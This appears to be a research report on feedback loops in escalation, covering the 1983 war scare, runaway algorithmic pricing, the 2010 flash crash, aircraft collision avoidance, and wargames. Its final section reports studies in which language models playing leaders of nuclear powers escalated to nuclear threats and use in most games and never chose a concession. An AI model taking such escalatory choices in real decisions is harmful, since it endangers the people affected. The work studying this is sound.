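The advisory board began its review after Perroots, about to retire, sent it his memorandum. Its staff read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews. The board concluded that Soviet leaders had genuinely feared a first strike and that American actions might have unintentionally put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It called Perroots's decision fortunate but ill-informed. It also criticized 1984 intelligence estimates that confidently dismissed Soviet fear as propaganda. CIA analysts had likewise argued in December 1983 that Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'", in an analysis published by the National Security Archive.

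The historian Simon Miles disputes the board's conclusion in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). He traces most of the evidence for a near-war to Gordievsky, who told the story in several books but could not recall whether the key telegrams arrived on November 8 or 9. The documents Gordievsky smuggled out confirm that RYaN existed, but none connects it to Able Archer. Miles describes RYaN as a fledgling research project, far from operational in 1983. Soviet officials' memoirs discuss other dangers of that year, such as the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner on September 1, but do not mention the exercise. Historians who use Eastern European archives have generally found less alarm than those who rely on Western ones.

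These objections weaken the claim that Soviet leaders expected an attack, but not the evidence that the Soviet military went on alert. Perroots stressed that Gordievsky knew nothing about the alert, so that evidence does not depend on him. The State Department's historians write that the Soviet military "unquestionably" reacted differently than it had to earlier exercises, but that the available evidence leaves the reason unclear. The alert may have reflected fear, a general policy of caution, internal politics or a wish to impress Washington.

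The dates also suggest that the Soviet air alert was a planned precaution. Miles dates the exercise to November 7 to 11, while Perroots remembered it starting on November 3. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017), a letter to the journal *Survival*, cites an Air Force report to dispute the view that the exercise ran from November 2 to 11. By either Miles's or Perroots's account, the Soviet air units went on alert before the exercise began, so they cannot have been reacting to the simulated release of nuclear weapons. The earlier exercises, or the expectation of this one, may have prompted the alert.

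The Soviet alert matters more to the question of feedback than the motive behind it. NATO practiced for war, the Soviet air force armed real aircraft, and American officers saw part of this and considered raising the real readiness of their own forces in response. All of this could have happened even if Soviet leaders did not believe that an attack was imminent. Their beliefs would have mattered more if Minter had raised his alert level. Gordievsky reported that analysts in Moscow expected an attack to come from the same NATO alert stage that American forces were then simulating. Soviet officers would have had to decide whether real preparations at that stage were part of the exercise.

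In a 1984 estimate, American analysts argued that Moscow could not have expected an attack, because it had limited its alert to selected air units. The Soviet side could have reasoned similarly about the bombers in 1978, taking a limited alert as a sign of limited fear. This inference is reasonable, but it depends on seeing the whole alert, and in November 1983 Perroots could see only part of it.

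### Where the loop closed and where it damped out

In September 1983 and January 1995, the disturbance seems to have stopped inside one country's chain of command. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 went further and changed the activity of real forces, but nobody has shown that the Soviet side responded. In October 1973, April 1978 and November 1983, one side clearly or apparently learned of the other's response. Each time, the side that learned of it either held its alert level or pulled back.

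This fits Bracken's expectation that alerts usually die out in peacetime. The 1973 alert is some evidence that they can also die out in a crisis. But no episode in the table reached the point that worried him most, where both sides are on high alert, have removed many of their usual checks and are still responding to each other.

The weak Soviet response to alarms may also have offset the strong American one and kept the loop gain below 1. American bombers were vulnerable on the ground, so an alarm produced a quick and visible response. Soviet missile forces were designed to wait, so an alarm could reach Moscow without any visible change in those forces. The Soviet air alert of 1983 shows that this restraint did not extend to every part of the force or every kind of warning sign.

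More information calms a confrontation only if it helps explain why the other side is acting. In 1983 Perroots stayed calm partly because he had not seen the most worrying evidence. Better and faster intelligence would have given him a more accurate picture of the Soviet air force, and perhaps a stronger reason to raise his own alert.

### What people did that a program might not have done

Perroots treated the Soviet alert as a reaction to NATO's own behavior. Raushenbakh's six-step scale counts every preparation by the other side as a new danger sign, without allowing for such reactions. Perroots had no model of Soviet procedures, but he knew that a large NATO exercise was under way and that the Soviet side was watching it. A program could make the same allowance if its designers had foreseen the situation. A program that compared aircraft readiness with a fixed threshold would have registered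 the armed fighter-bombers without taking the exercise into account.

In the mid-1970s, according to Podvig, a malfunction automatically sent about thirty Soviet missile command centers an order to go on combat alert. One division obeyed, but officers in all the others recognized the order as a mistake and disobeyed it. If thirty copies of the same program had received the order, they would probably all have made the same choice, right or wrong. In the American false alarm of 1979, by contrast, missile and submarine bases changed their alert level automatically.

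Human judgment sometimes failed to damp escalation. Soviet officers made the decision to shoot down the Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot air-defense system shot down two friendly aircraft because they trusted incorrect radar identifications, although people had the final authority to fire. Horowitz and colleagues cite army investigators who found a culture of "trusting the system without question". Petrov may have found it easier to doubt his system because it was new and unreliable. As warning systems improve, officers may become less willing to overrule them on the rare occasions when they are wrong.

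### How much eight cases can show

The evidence is incomplete on both sides. Podvig says there is virtually no documentary evidence of Soviet accidents, so historians depend on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He is still fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. American officials have removed many passages from the documents on 1983. Nobody has published a Soviet account of what Moscow saw in November 1979 or June 1980, so it is impossible to tell whether the feedback loops in those cases were closed.

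There are also too few cases to rule out a large risk. If the eight episodes were independent and each had a 31 percent chance of causing a runaway, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of them did. For the three episodes in which the other side apparently saw the response, the chance per episode that gives the same result is 63 percent. These percentages are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it.

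The list is also a biased sample, because a runaway that ended in a large nuclear war might have left no historians to record it. A runaway that stopped at a very high alert level would probably have left some public trace, so its absence from these cases is evidence that such events were uncommon. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Petrov had called the alarm real or Minter had raised his alert level, so nobody can count how often those choices would have ended badly.

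The old sources of damping may no longer be in place. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use on reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision added large attacks by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects that the underlying procedures have changed little and that the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain. But if Russia came to rely on launch on warning, its officers would have much less time than their predecessors had to wait for an alarm to prove false.

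## Linked automated systems in markets and aviation

Civilian automated systems leave better records than nuclear alerts do. Shopping sites display their prices and exchanges log every trade, while accounts of nuclear alerts seldom establish what the other side saw or why it acted as it did. In a few civilian cases, people have reconstructed a feedback loop almost step by step, and in one the loop gain can be calculated to several decimal places.

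### Two sellers and a book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in a biology laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Michael Eisen, the head of the laboratory, found the reason by watching the prices change, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

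Each rule made some commercial sense. Eisen guessed that profnath had a copy and wanted to offer the lowest price by a small amount, while bordeebook had no copy and needed a margin because it would have to buy one from another seller if an order came in. The table shows what each rule does when the rival's price stays at $100 and when the two rules react to each other.

| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
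| profnath's rule, rival fixed at $100 | Price goes to $99.83 and stays there |
| bordeebook's rule, rival fixed at $100 | Price goes to $127.06 and stays there |
| Both rules together | Both prices rise by 26.8 percent in each cycle |

The loop gain per cycle is 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. When Eisen's laboratory first saw the prices, the more expensive copy cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. At that gain, its price should have reached $3,536,675 after two cycles, and Eisen recorded a price within a dollar of that. After ten cycles, at one a day, it should have reached about $23.7 million, and it peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18.

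A price of $106 rising at the same rate would take about 41 days to reach $1.73 million, so the two programs may have been raising each other's prices for weeks before anyone noticed. Eisen notes that neither program checked whether its price was sensible. A price ceiling in either one would have stopped the growth. If profnath had never charged more than $200, bordeebook would have stopped at about $254.

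On April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.2706 times as much. The lower prices did not change the loop gain. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports that the price was back up at $237.19 on April 23. That is not a whole number of cycles from the reset, so someone may also have changed a price by hand. By April 26 profnath was no longer competing, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011). In an alert system, an order to stand down has the same weakness as the price drop, since it lowers the alert level but leaves in place the rules that raised it.

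### The market crash of May 6, 2010

The Amazon loop involved two programs and cost almost no one any money. A much larger loop may have operated on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, when American share prices fell 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades on a single electronic exchange.

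Traders were already nervous about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m., before the main disturbance, the value of orders waiting to buy E-mini contracts had fallen by more than half, from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. These orders damp price falls, because sellers have to use them up before the price can drop further.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished the sale in about 20 minutes. When the company had sold on this scale before, using some manual trading and algorithms that did consider price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

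The rule could feed on itself. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a short commentary on the official findings, picks out the loop: the first sales increased trading volume, and higher volume made the program sell faster. A simple model shows when this would become dangerous. Suppose that V contracts a minute would change hands anyway, and that each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading, counting the sale itself and any resales. The program's sales per minute, s, then settle where

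s = 0.09 × (V + ms)

The loop gain is 0.09m. If m is 5, the gain is 0.45 and the program sells 1.8 times as fast as it would if its own sales did not affect volume. If m is 10, it sells ten times as fast as it would without that effect. If m is above about 11, the selling rate does not settle. Nobody has measured m, and the trading records alone are not enough to calculate it, because the program would have sold 9 percent of the volume whatever caused that volume.

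Other automated traders provided much of the volume. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding large amounts, built up about 3,300 contracts during the early selling. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, and the price fell by about 3 percent. Then they began passing contracts among themselves. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, nearly half of the total volume, but their combined holdings changed by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7 percent in roughly the same period. By then, a program that used volume as a sign of willing buyers was mostly measuring the reactions of other programs.

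### What the five-second pause did

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the exchange's software suspends trading when it finds that a cascade of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points. Many traders leave these orders to sell automatically if the price drops to a certain level, and one such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. During the pause traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. The exchange then reopens with an auction that sets a single starting price.

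When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop. The selling program, which was the original disturbance, was still running. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes afterward, more than twice as fast. Prices rose despite the faster selling because other traders responded to it differently.

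According to a 2014 version of the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues, traders who were reducing their holdings for the day sold 83,599 contracts net while prices were falling, and those increasing theirs bought only 49,665. During the recovery, the same kinds of traders sold 110,177 and bought 110,369, so buyers now matched the sellers, who were still selling.

The pause therefore gives some support to the idea that briefly breaking a loop can end a runaway even when the outside cause continues. It stopped trades from setting off other trades, while people could still see the prices and decide what they were willing to pay. But the evidence comes from only one event, which can't be rerun without the pause. The price might have been close to its lowest point anyway, since a 5 percent fall with no obvious cause attracts bargain hunters.

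In the market for individual shares, many separate pauses made matters worse, though each was a sensible precaution. At about 2:45 many trading firms' systems stopped automatically because prices had moved too far. The CFTC and SEC staff found that people at these firms then had to work out whether the data were wrong or a catastrophe had occurred that they had not heard about. Some firms returned with less generous prices, and a significant number withdrew completely. This left almost no buyers for the sell orders still arriving. Some shares sold for a penny each, at placeholder prices nobody had expected to use, and others were bought for $100,000 each.

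Both kinds of pause interrupted automatic trading, but the exchange's pause applied to everyone in the E-mini at once and ended with a common restart procedure. The firms' pauses removed the buyers and left the sellers' orders active. A military equivalent of the firms' pauses might be one side shutting down its automated responses while the other side's continued. That would remove one reaction from the loop, but the first side would have a reason to hesitate because the shutdown would leave it exposed.

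Regulators extended the common pause to individual shares after the crash. Under the new SEC rule, trading in a share stopped for five minutes if its price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. The exchange where the E-mini trades still has an automatic brake of this kind, which Databento's *Market Halts, Volatility Interrupts, and Price Bands* (2025) describes as a limit on how far and how fast a price can move.

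### What caused the crash

The official account gives the selling program a central role, but researchers still disagree about why a sale of 75,000 contracts had such a large effect. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by their behavior on that day and the three days before it. The 16 accounts they class as high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts over those four days, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Their trading pattern also did not change significantly as prices fell. On Thursday they used the same rules that had caused no trouble from Monday to Wednesday, much as in Raushenbakh's argument, where no machine has to malfunction.

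The same paper's 2014 version estimated how high-frequency traders usually reacted to price. In the three days before the crash, they bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by the smallest possible step than in a second when it did not move. This is positive feedback. More traditional market makers bought about 14 fewer contracts when the price rose, which has a damping effect. High-frequency traders accounted for about 34 percent of the volume in those three days, compared with about 10 percent for the market makers.

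That version concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. The later, published version is more cautious, noting that prices and holdings affect each other at the same time, so a correlation between them does not show which is driving the other, a problem common to closed loops.

Kirilenko and colleagues cite work by Menkveld and Yueshen suggesting that the trading that normally keeps the E-mini's price in line with a fund tracking the same share index may have failed. Another group found signs of abnormal order flow in the hours before the crash. The market data firm Nanex argued that the large seller placed only orders that waited for a buyer, whereas Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were for immediate sale. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, a practice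 known as spoofing, and alleged that this had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, but his plea did not establish how much his orders affected the crash.

These explanations are mostly compatible with a feedback loop, but they differ over which disturbance started it and which reaction amplified it most. Investigators could not agree even though they had a record of every trade and the trading account behind it.

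### Measuring a branching ratio

Researchers can also estimate a branching ratio from trading data, using price changes in place of alerts. They usually use the Hawkes process, a model first widely used for earthquakes and their aftershocks. It divides events into those with outside causes, which arrive at a background rate μ, and those triggered by earlier events. If the branching ratio n is below 1, the overall rate of events is μ/(1 − n), and the share triggered by earlier events is n.

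Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette applied this model to E-mini price changes in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012). They fitted it separately to windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes throughout every trading day from 1998 to 2010. Their estimate of n rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 after 2007. By this measure, outside news caused about 70 percent of price changes at the start and less than 30 percent at the end. They argued that heavier trading alone did not explain the increase. If they are right, the share of price changes triggered by earlier price changes rose greatly as automated trading spread.

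*Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013) disputed the result, arguing that a short window misses slow reactions. If a price change at 10 a.m. triggers another at noon, a 30-minute window counts the second as an outside event, so the estimate of n is too low. Allowing for reactions that take hours or days, the paper found n close to 1 throughout 1998 to 2011. On this view, automation made the market's reactions to itself faster but not stronger, because the market was already near the point where chains of events stop dying out.

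Hardiman and Bouchaud later supported this with a shortcut in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014). It requires only a count of events in many long windows of equal length:

n ≈ 1 − √(mean count / variance of the count)

If events are independent, the mean and variance of the counts are equal and n is 0. If the windows average 100 events with a variance of 10,000, n is 0.9. The variance is higher in this case because triggered events arrive in clusters.

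But counts can be uneven for other reasons, which was Filimonov and Sornette's main reply. Suppose events are independent, but half of the windows fall on quiet days with an average of 50 events and half on busy days with an average of 150. The overall mean is 100 and the variance is 2,600, so the formula gives n ≈ 0.80 although no event has triggered any other. Filimonov and Sornette showed that in fuller versions of the model, too, changes in the background rate can push the estimate to 1. In 2019 Spencer Wheatley, Alexander Wehrli and Sornette let the background rate vary and used statistical tests to choose how much it varied. They rejected the claim that n was 1 in the markets they studied.

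The later result seems more convincing because trading is busier on some days than on others, and a model has to allow for that before it attributes clusters to triggering. However, one of the original disputants helped produce it, and a model with a flexible background rate can count some real slow reactions as background activity. The difference matters a great deal because the average chain of events is short at n = 0.7 but infinite at n = 1.

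An estimate for nuclear alerts would also have to separate alerts triggered by earlier alerts from those caused by changing background conditions, but the data would be a handful of episodes rather than millions of price changes.

### Collision avoidance

Coupling can also make two automated systems safer. Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. Each aircraft's TCAS queries nearby aircraft by radio and uses the replies to estimate their distance and altitude. If it predicts a near miss, it first alerts the crew to the traffic. It then instructs them to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach.

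If each crew chose a direction at random, half of the time they would both climb or both descend. TCAS avoids this by exchanging intentions as well as positions. The equipment on one aircraft picks the direction that should give more separation and sends the other a message that rules out the conflicting maneuver. If the first aircraft is going to climb, the message restricts the second to passing below. Occasionally both choose the same direction at almost the same moment, and the aircraft with the higher unique identification number then reverses its choice.

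This is a closed loop, since each aircraft's movements affect the other's instructions, but the reaction has the opposite sign from that in Raushenbakh's pair of alert systems. When one aircraft goes up, the other goes down, which increases the distance between them. The designers could arrange this because manufacturers follow a common published standard and test their equipment against it. The pilots of both aircraft also want the same outcome, so neither side has a reason to send a false message or suspect one.

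### The Überlingen collision

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had working TCAS. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations during maintenance that had disabled part of his warning system and his main telephone lines. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend.

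Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The two instructions were compatible, but the Tupolev's contradicted the controller's. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the crew kept descending. The controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions, repeated his order to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided 43 seconds after the controller's first instruction, killing all 71 people on board.

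Germany's accident investigation bureau, in its 2004 report, named as immediate causes the controller's failure to notice the conflict in time and the Tupolev crew's decision to follow his order against the TCAS instruction. It also blamed international and national regulations and the manuals from the manufacturer and the airline, which were incomplete and partly contradicted one another on what a pilot should do in this situation. A crew could reasonably have thought that the controller had priority.

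The automatic coordination depended on both crews obeying it, but one crew followed instructions from a second channel instead. Neither aircraft was reacting more and more strongly to the other, so this was not a runaway. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would almost certainly have passed safely. They would also have had a good chance of doing so if neither crew had followed it, because the Boeing had been flying level until its crew received a TCAS instruction to descend.

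A similar event over Japan in January 2001 had come close to a much larger disaster. A controller confused two airliners and told one to descend. TCAS instructed the same aircraft to climb, but its crew followed the controller, while the other aircraft descended on its own TCAS instruction. One pilot saw the other aircraft in time to avoid it, but the violent maneuver injured many passengers. Before Überlingen, the incident had not led to a clear worldwide rule on whether crews should follow TCAS or the controller.

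Afterward, international rules made it explicit that pilots should follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise. Engineers also changed the software. The version in use in 2002 could reverse its instructions during an encounter, but it often failed to when the two aircraft stayed within about 100 feet of each other in altitude. The next version checks whether each aircraft is moving as instructed and, if one is not, can reverse the instruction to the aircraft that is complying.

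At Überlingen, human intervention undid an automatic measure that was working, although earlier cases in which officers rejected false alarms make such intervention look like a safeguard. Petrov had reason to doubt a new and unreliable sensor, while the Tupolev's crew had two firm but conflicting instructions and no agreed way to choose between them. Requiring a person to make the final decision helps only if that person has better information than the machine, or at least knows which source to trust.

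### From flash crash to flash war

Writers on military automation have used the flash crash of May 2010 to describe how a war might start. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), by Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, describes a hypothetical crisis in which two swarms of armed robots watch each other at close range. Each swarm would have to react within seconds or risk destruction, so one could start an exchange of fire if its software mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. Paul Scharre developed the comparison with the crash in *Army of None* (2018), using the term "flash war" for such a conflict.

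The comparison has a sound basis because trading firms and armed forces both keep their programs secret, compete on speed and cannot fully test their systems against those of their rivals. The crash also supports the analogy's main claim, that programs working normally can together produce a result no designer wanted, and can do so before people understand what is happening.

The flash crash is a much weaker guide to how such an episode would end. The E-mini had a single operator that set the rules for every participant and could stop them all at once. Scharre himself notes that regulators can install circuit breakers in a market, but no referee can call a time-out in a war. After the market closed on May 6, the exchanges also agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices, but armed conflict has no procedure for reversing attacks.

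Markets and military rivals also have different incentives. When a sound company's share price falls sharply, investors can profit by buying, which helps push the price back up. This damping may fail for a few minutes but usually returns. A country that lowers its alert level while its opponent stays ready takes a risk and makes no profit from it. TCAS shows that opposing reactions can be designed to cancel out, but adversaries copying it would have to believe each other's messages.

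Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. Trading firms let their programs act thousands of times a minute, and a single bad trade usually costs little. Governments rarely allow a weapon to fire at another country's forces without a person's approval, and commanders have strong reasons to avoid weapons they cannot control. Thousands of accounts traded the E-mini on May 6, whereas an unexpected reaction has fewer places to begin in a confrontation between two states. Most forces also take far longer to move than an order takes to reach an exchange, so leaders may have time to consider the other side's actions. The analogy fits best where weapons can reach each other within seconds, as with drones or missile defenses at close range, and where a government has already authorized the software to fire.

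## Wargames and simulations with people and language models

Researchers can invent a crisis between two hostile countries and have people or programs play it out. Such a crisis resembles a confrontation between armed forces more closely than cases from markets and airliners do. Researchers can also rerun the crisis with one thing changed, which historians cannot do.

Researchers could test for feedback by changing whether the opponent reacts to the player. In one version, the opponent follows a script that the player's actions cannot affect, so the loop is open. In the other, the opponent responds to the player, which closes the loop. If all else is equal, any difference between the versions in how far the player escalates comes from the interaction.

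The fairest script would be a recording of B's moves in an ordinary game between players A and B. The researchers would then run the game twice more, each time sending A one false report of danger. In one run B would repeat its recorded moves, and in the other B would react to what A does. The table shows the result in the simple model used earlier, assuming each side reacts at 0.9 of the other's level, the false report adds 1, and A's level in the ordinary game is 0.5.

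| Game | B's moves | A's final level |
|---|---|---|
| No false report | B reacts | 0.5 |
| False report | B repeats its recorded moves | 1.5 |
| False report | B reacts | 5.8 |

A's own response to the report adds 1 level, and feedback adds another 4.3. People and language models can behave differently from one game to the next, so a real experiment would need many games of each kind.

Three of the most relevant studies each ran only half of this comparison. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes games against a scripted opponent. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame with autonomous forces on both sides. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had language models play against each other.

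Testing players only against each other, or only against a fixed script, can mislead. Suppose two players start at level 0 and each goes up one level every turn, whatever the other does. After ten turns both are at level 10. If each player instead goes one level above the other's last move, both still reach level 10 after ten turns, and the records of the two games are identical. Against a script that stays at 0, the first kind of player still climbs to 10, while the second goes to 1 and stops. So the climb in the first game comes from the players' own dispositions, and the climb in the second comes from their interaction.

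### People against a scripted rival

In early 2023 CSIS asked 29 people, each with at least ten years of national security experience, to make decisions for a fictional country called Green. Green's ally was in a territorial dispute with another country, Purple, and Green and Purple both had nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. The designers fixed Purple's moves in advance. Purple first struck bases in the ally's territory and later attacked Green's satellites and early-warning radars.

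The players were randomly split into two groups whose briefings differed only in whether they described Purple's AI capabilities or left them unknown. In the first round, each player picked three responses from a list of 24, and the two groups' choices did not differ significantly. CSIS took this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

The evidence is weak because each group had only about 15 people. With groups that small, the experiment would miss, about half the time, even a rise from 60 to 90 percent in the share choosing a particular response. It also tested how people respond to information about a rival's AI, not how the AI itself behaves.

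Both groups wanted to send more surveillance forces to the region, and some players worried that Purple's automated systems would misread the move. The deployment could have been the first step of a feedback loop, but Purple's next move was already scripted, so Purple could not react to it.

CSIS considers such a misreading unlikely because wars are rare and surveillance is common, so a program trained on past events should rate the new deployment as probably harmless too. But a program that correctly rates war as improbable can still raise the alert, because a government that thinks missing an attack is a hundred times worse than a false alarm should respond once the chance of an attack reaches about 1 percent.

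### RAND's game with autonomous forces

Wong describes the scenario in the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant regional power, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. All of them had AI and autonomous systems. Her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much. In the game, the fighting caused human casualties, and the first deaths made the rest of play much tenser. Wong says the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage.

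Players also signaled resolve by changing how much independence they gave their systems. Unlike an ordinary increase in readiness, this can change how strongly a side reacts afterward. If each side reacts at 0.7 times the other's level, the loop gain is 0.49 and a disturbance dies out. If both sides show resolve by choosing settings that raise their reactions to 1.1 times the other's level, the loop gain is 1.21 and the same disturbance grows, even though each side intended only to send a message.

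RAND reports that the speed of the autonomous systems in its wargame led to inadvertent escalation. One game is not enough to establish that speed was the cause, because that would require replaying the crisis with slower weapons to see whether it still escalated. The systems were also imaginary, so their behavior had to come from the people who designed, ran or played the game. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, notes that wargames usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, and give players a strong bias toward action.

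A single game can still reveal a sequence of events that its designers had not considered. Wong recalls Schelling's remark that nobody, however intelligent, can list things that have not occurred to them. The use of autonomy settings as signals is a good example, which designers can now test properly.

The study also suggested that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding de-escalation signals. Burgess Laird, one of its contributing authors, developed this point in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). If one side reduces its operations to make room for diplomacy, weapons programmed to exploit every opening might treat the lull as a chance to attack. Such programming would reverse the pattern on Raushenbakh's six-step scale, where a voluntary step down by one side brought the other side down too. Laird's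 argument is about how designers might program such weapons, and the game did not measure this effect.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text. They can produce written answers, including decisions in a game, and are much easier to assemble than a room of experts. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues used language models to play eight simulated nations, and all five models they tested showed some escalation.

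That result does not show whether people would have done the same. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compared 107 national security experts with simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. He objects that these earlier studies typically used single decisions or simplified payoffs, which left players little room to learn about each other or build a reputation.

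Payne's own study, published in February 2026, used longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both sides declared an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, but Payne gave each one a number to measure escalation.

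The table shows how often each model reached four levels on his scale. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself.

| Level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic attack (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

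At least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games. This figure may overstate how often anyone fired a nuclear weapon, because the scale places a threat of strategic attack well above tactical use. A side that only made the threat would also count as having crossed the lower threshold. In one game, Claude described this threat in its reasoning as "staying below actual nuclear use".

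All-out war, level 1,000, occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, by turn 4 of a scenario about fear of a first strike. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and this caused the other two cases by raising GPT-5.2's actions from levels 950 and 725 to 1,000.

No model chose any of the eight available concessions. The mildest action any of them chose was returning to the starting line, which made up about 7 percent of their choices.

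### What a deadline changed

Twelve of the games had a deadline, and the other nine could run for up to 40 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six appearances, and its median peak level was 175. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in all eight appearances, and its median peak was 900. If deadlines made no difference and the appearances were independent, a split this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both kinds of game.

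This is a large change, but Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully attribute it to time pressure, because only certain scenarios had deadlines. For example, a crisis over a government's survival had a deadline, while a test of an alliance did not. A government fighting for its survival might take more extreme action even with unlimited time. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

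A deadline can also cause escalation without any feedback. A side that is losing on the last turn no longer benefits from a reputation for restraint, and the game ends before its opponent can retaliate. On turn 11 of one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory and thought GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening because GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won.

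These deadlines marked the end of the crisis, unlike the few minutes an officer has to decide whether a radar warning is real. The results therefore provide little evidence about launch on warning.

### Disposition, interaction and the rules

In Payne's games the opponent could always react, so when both sides escalated, the cause could have been either the models' own dispositions or their reactions to each other. In his alliance scenario, when GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went above nuclear signaling in 40 turns. When GPT-5.2 played Claude, the highest level was 575, which Payne calls a moderate spiral. But GPT-5.2 never went above 250 in this scenario, so Claude must have done most of the escalating. This looks more like one side exploiting the other's restraint than two sides escalating in response to each other.

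Changing the opponent cannot settle the question, because a different model differs in disposition as well as in how it reacts. Claude might also have escalated to 575 against a scripted opponent that stayed at one level.

The rules of the game were a third possible cause. After each turn, the side that had taken the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. Even a player that ignored its opponent's intentions therefore had a reason to escalate. The rules may also help explain why no model made a concession, since conceding was likely to lose territory. Payne's suggested explanations are that training may have made concessions difficult, or that the models treated them as disastrous for their reputation.

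He had each model play both countries and found that its behavior stayed distinctive in either role. This helps show that the differences between models did not come from the roles. Switching roles cannot show whether something that affected all the models, such as the territory rule or scenario instructions that "this opportunity may not come again", pushed them toward escalation.

Payne also found that opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, and concluded that nuclear threats usually provoked counter-escalation. But players who seldom de-escalated under any circumstances would produce a similar figure, so it would be useful to compare it with the de-escalation rate after non-nuclear actions.

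The accidents in his simulation could provide better evidence of feedback. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of going one to three steps higher than the player chose. The simulation showed the opponent the action but not that it was an accident, so it was in effect producing false danger signs at random. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games.

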